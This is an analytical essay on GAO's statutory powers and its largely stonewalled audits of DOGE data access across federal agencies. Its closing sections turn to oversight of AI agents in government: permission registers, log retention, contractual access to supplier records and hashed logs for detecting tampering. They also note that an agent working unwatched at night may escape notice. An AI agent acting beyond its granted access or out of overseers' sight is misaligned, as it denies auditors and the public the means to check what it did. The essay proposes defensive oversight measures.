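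2. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, the director of OMB, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.

3. Twenty days after that report, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish disobedience as contempt.

On paper, then, GAO can be in court about six weeks after its first formal letter.

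Congress exempted some records from such a lawsuit, including those on foreign intelligence and those that another statute specifically shields from GAO. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying that the record is of a kind agencies may keep from the public, such as privileged legal advice or law enforcement files, and that disclosing it would be reasonably likely to substantially impair the government's operations. Vought, the current OMB director, has said he doesn't think GAO should exist, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

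In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, lacked standing. Congress responded in 2017 with a law requiring courts to recognise GAO's authority to obtain records, including by suing. But standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive, so a judge might still dismiss a new suit.

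### Inspectors general after the dismissals

An inspector general works inside an agency, has a legal right to its records and can subpoena documents from companies. The president may remove one, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person.

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, cites the firings as an example of the administration openly flouting laws that both parties had supported. Eight of those dismissed sued, including the inspectors general of Veterans Affairs, Education and the Small Business Administration. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the required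 notice and remove them again a month later. If other judges follow her reasoning, the law will give inspectors general little protection beyond 30 days' warning.

The inspectors general's offices kept working. The Treasury's inspector general published the payment audit, and the VA's inspector general investigated chatbots in hospitals while the department left GAO's questions about DOGE unanswered. Reuters (2025) reported that the inspector general for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, had agreed in 2025 to review some of DOGE's activities there. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* reported that a federal watchdog audit later found the bureau had been slow to fix serious security weaknesses and had not consistently tracked its data, and that staff losses had added to the problem.

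This output is only partly reassuring, because nobody can count the investigations that a dismissed inspector general would have started or that a successor decided against.

### Subpoenas and whistleblowers

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony from agencies, companies and individuals. The majority party controls this power, usually through the committee's chair. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, while Democrats requested GAO's main DOGE audits. Senator Elizabeth Warren could therefore only urge Congress to "start sending subpoenas", as she did in NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. Even a subpoena can fail, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute an official for criminal contempt.

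Rapallo argues that a minority party still has many useful tools, including rights under chamber rules and federal laws, information from other sources and its own published reports. For example, the Senate report on DOGE's cloud copy of the Numident relied on whistleblowers. The staff could publish what the whistleblowers told them but could not make the Social Security Administration open the server.

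Federal law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority. They can go to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. Trump dismissed the head of that office in February 2025. The protection mostly helps after an agency has punished someone, so coming forward still takes courage. Employees' disclosures were nonetheless the fastest warnings in the DOGE cases.

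### Six agencies and more than 23 systems

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what DOGE teams could do at six agencies. The most senior Democrats on several congressional committees had asked for the audit, along with five other Democrats, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026).

The CFPB, the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in all. The systems held personal information and were used to manage contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine whether team members could view the personal information or change any data. The Small Business Administration and the VA did not identify which systems their teams could access.

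The CFPB gave the most information about access, describing the levels its team had in eight systems. It also showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training. Bureau policy requires such training before anyone uses the data and makes no exception for staff on short-term loan from elsewhere, according to *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on GAO's report.

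Education told GAO that two of its six team members had access to its systems and network, but did not say what level of access they had. It produced signed rules of behaviour for five of the six and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. It also did not make clear whether anyone had administrator rights or could delete material from its websites, Bracken reported. The SEC showed that one team member's background check was under way and that another's dated from 2017, but would not confirm that the 2017 check had ended favourably. NOAA, the Small Business Administration and the VA supplied no information about their controls.

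None of this establishes that anyone misused data. But an auditor can't tell an agency with excellent controls from one with none if neither hands over its records. At the Treasury, by contrast, GAO had the access tickets, account settings and logs, so it could establish that employee B never used the write access granted by mistake.

### The agencies' reasons and GAO's answers

The CFPB, Education and the SEC attributed some of the gaps to pending litigation or the nature of the information. GAO answered that neither reason reduces its statutory right to the records. Its reading on litigation fits the statute, which does not list a pending case as an exception. The OMB director might, however, be able to exempt some privileged legal papers by certifying them.

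The Department of Health and Human Services made a stranger version of the litigation argument in another GAO inquiry into DOGE. It had provided many documents but refused GAO's requests for screenshots and a routine walk-through of its systems. A Democratic congressman wrote that the department feared its answers to GAO might not match what it had produced in court, according to *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. If so, the department could have solved the problem by giving GAO and the court the same documents. The department said it had been responsive and had supplied extensive information.

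The Education Department wanted GAO to guarantee that personal details about DOGE staff would stay confidential, Bureaucracy Times reported. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained and protected such material, including from these agencies. By law, GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency head would have to, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks. The department's worry still has some basis, because the same statute does not let GAO withhold information from Congress. A list of job titles and permissions, with the names removed, would have answered most of GAO's questions.

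NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at a ranking member's request. The SEC took a similar view, according to Bureaucracy Times. GAO said it had "ample statutory authority". The agencies are partly right. Under the U.S. Code, GAO must evaluate a program if either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and a request from one minority member does not create that duty. But the Code also directs GAO to evaluate programs on the Comptroller General's own initiative. The law does not bar the Comptroller General from acting on a Democrat's suggestion, and GAO's right to records does not depend on who made the suggestion.

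The CFPB also complained of the burden and, according to Bureaucracy Times, called the inquiry a "fishing expedition". Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026) reported that GAO had already told the bureau during an earlier audit that it was still legally obliged to provide information. The burden argument seems especially weak here because the bureau has to know who has an account, and what the account can do, for its own security.

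The VA and the Small Business Administration gave no reasons. Bureaucracy Times reported that GAO asked the VA repeatedly from April 2025 to May 2026, and that the department confirmed in June that it would not answer or explain why.

### DOGE staff in the Executive Office of the President

GAO's August 2026 review counted 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office. GAO also asked whether they had completed ethics and federal records training and filed financial disclosures. Nine agencies provided answers about 64 of them.

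| Requirement | Completed, of 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics training | 49 | 77% |
| Financial disclosure | 38 | 59% |
| Records management training | 18 | 28% |

These shares may be too low, because 28 of the 64 were on loan and some should have met the requirements at their home agencies. Even so, the figure for records training is poor. NOTUS reported that only three of 21 at the General Services Administration had completed it. Someone who doesn't know which messages and files are federal records can easily delete ones an auditor will later need.

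The Executive Office told GAO that DOGE staff received the same training as its other staff, but it supplied no training records or disclosures and did not respond to interview requests. Ten agencies did not answer in time. Four of them (the CFPB, Education, the VA and the Small Business Administration) were also among the six in the September review, and a fifth, the Commerce Department, is NOAA's parent agency. The Department of Homeland Security answered a January request on 24 July, one day after GAO's cut-off.

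The disclosures matter because at least 27 of the 206 were special government employees, temporary staff who often keep outside business interests. The Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics programs across the executive branch, last reviewed the Executive Office's program in 2023. It says it does not plan to review the DOGE Service's program in the next four years because the temporary organisation within the Service has closed.

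### Persuasion instead of a lawsuit

GAO does not appear to have sued over any of the DOGE records. NOTUS reported that in May 2026 GAO's leaders told staff to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies and to track missed deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, acknowledged "some outright denials" but said that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work. GAO does not count how many of its audits run into refusals.

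Persuasion has worked before. When President Biden's Education Department repeatedly delayed handing over information, members of Congress intervened, and GAO got enough to expose serious errors in the federal student aid form. But this works only if the agency wants to please the members who intervene. In a lawsuit, a court would decide instead of the agency, but GAO could lose. If the court ruled that GAO lacked standing to sue, every other agency would know it could safely refuse GAO's requests.

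GAO may also lack the leadership for such a gamble. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Government Executive's *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (2026) reported that Congress was still searching for a successor eleven months later. The refusals have continued. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the bureau had not answered questions about how it maintains and analyses consumer complaints. The bureau's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

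### From access to published finding

Each delay in the table runs from the earliest known date of the access or other events. For the six agencies, that date is 5 February 2025, when Wired reported that a DOGE engineer had access at NOAA. Eleven weeks later, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) cited the story in a request to GAO.

| Inquiry or disclosure | Events began | Made public or sent to Congress | Delay |
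|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's disclosure on the Labor Relations Board | March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | Six weeks at most |
| Government's corrections in the Social Security case | 7 March 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 10 months |
| GAO on the Labor Relations Board | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2026 | 12 months |
| GAO on Treasury payment systems | 31 January 2025 | 28 April 2026 | 15 months |
| Treasury inspector general on payment systems | 31 January 2025 | June 2026 | At least 16 months |
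| GAO on DOGE staff in the Executive Office | 20 January 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 18 months |
| GAO on six agencies | 5 February 2025 | 29 September 2026 | Nearly 20 months |

The employee was quick partly because he or she could make an allegation without verifying it first. Refusals to provide records explain only some of the longer delays, since the Treasury supplied its records and the audit still took 15 months. Auditors have to collect evidence, test it, and give the agency a chance to comment on a draft. Even with the government's full cooperation, a careful report would probably take most of a year.

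An AI agent that opened one record a second from 31 January 2025 would have opened about 39 million by the day GAO published its Treasury findings. An audit published that late can't limit the damage, but it can still show that an agency approves access carelessly, which is useful to know before the next approval. Findings about the agent's behaviour will go out of date sooner, because the supplier may have replaced the model more than once by then.

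### Records to create before an agent starts

Evidence can also be lost during these delays. OMB's logging rules require agencies to keep logs for up to 12 months, depending on their level, and GAO spent about 14 months asking the VA for information. Unless another rule required the VA to keep them longer, it could lawfully have deleted logs from the first weeks of a DOGE team's work while GAO was still waiting for answers. Agencies should have to preserve an agent's logs from the day an auditor first asks about the agent, even if they dispute the request.

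Most of the questions GAO could not answer in 18 months at six agencies concerned simple facts that an agency could record on the day it grants access. For an AI agent, a short register entry would list each system, the exact permissions, the approving official, the responsible employee, the model version and the start and end dates. Whenever any of these changed, the agency would save a new copy of the entry, along with the agent's instructions and test results. An auditor could then find these facts within an hour.

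The company that supplies the model may also hold some of the evidence. GAO can subpoena a company's records only if a law or the company's agreement already gives GAO the right to see them. The safest course is to write that right into the contract, for both GAO and the inspector general, before the agent handles any records.

These records matter more for agents than for people because fewer people see what agents do. Employees at the National Labor Relations Board and the Social Security Administration noticed what DOGE staff were doing and reported it. If an AI agent takes over the work of a dozen clerks and runs at night, nobody may be there to notice what it does.

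An agency could also send the register and logs to its inspector general as it creates them, without waiting for a request. GAO could receive only the hashes of the log entries, which would let it detect later changes to the log without revealing anything useful about anyone's pension or tax return. If the agency refused to hand over the log itself, GAO would still have to start by writing to the agency head and waiting 20 days for a reply.
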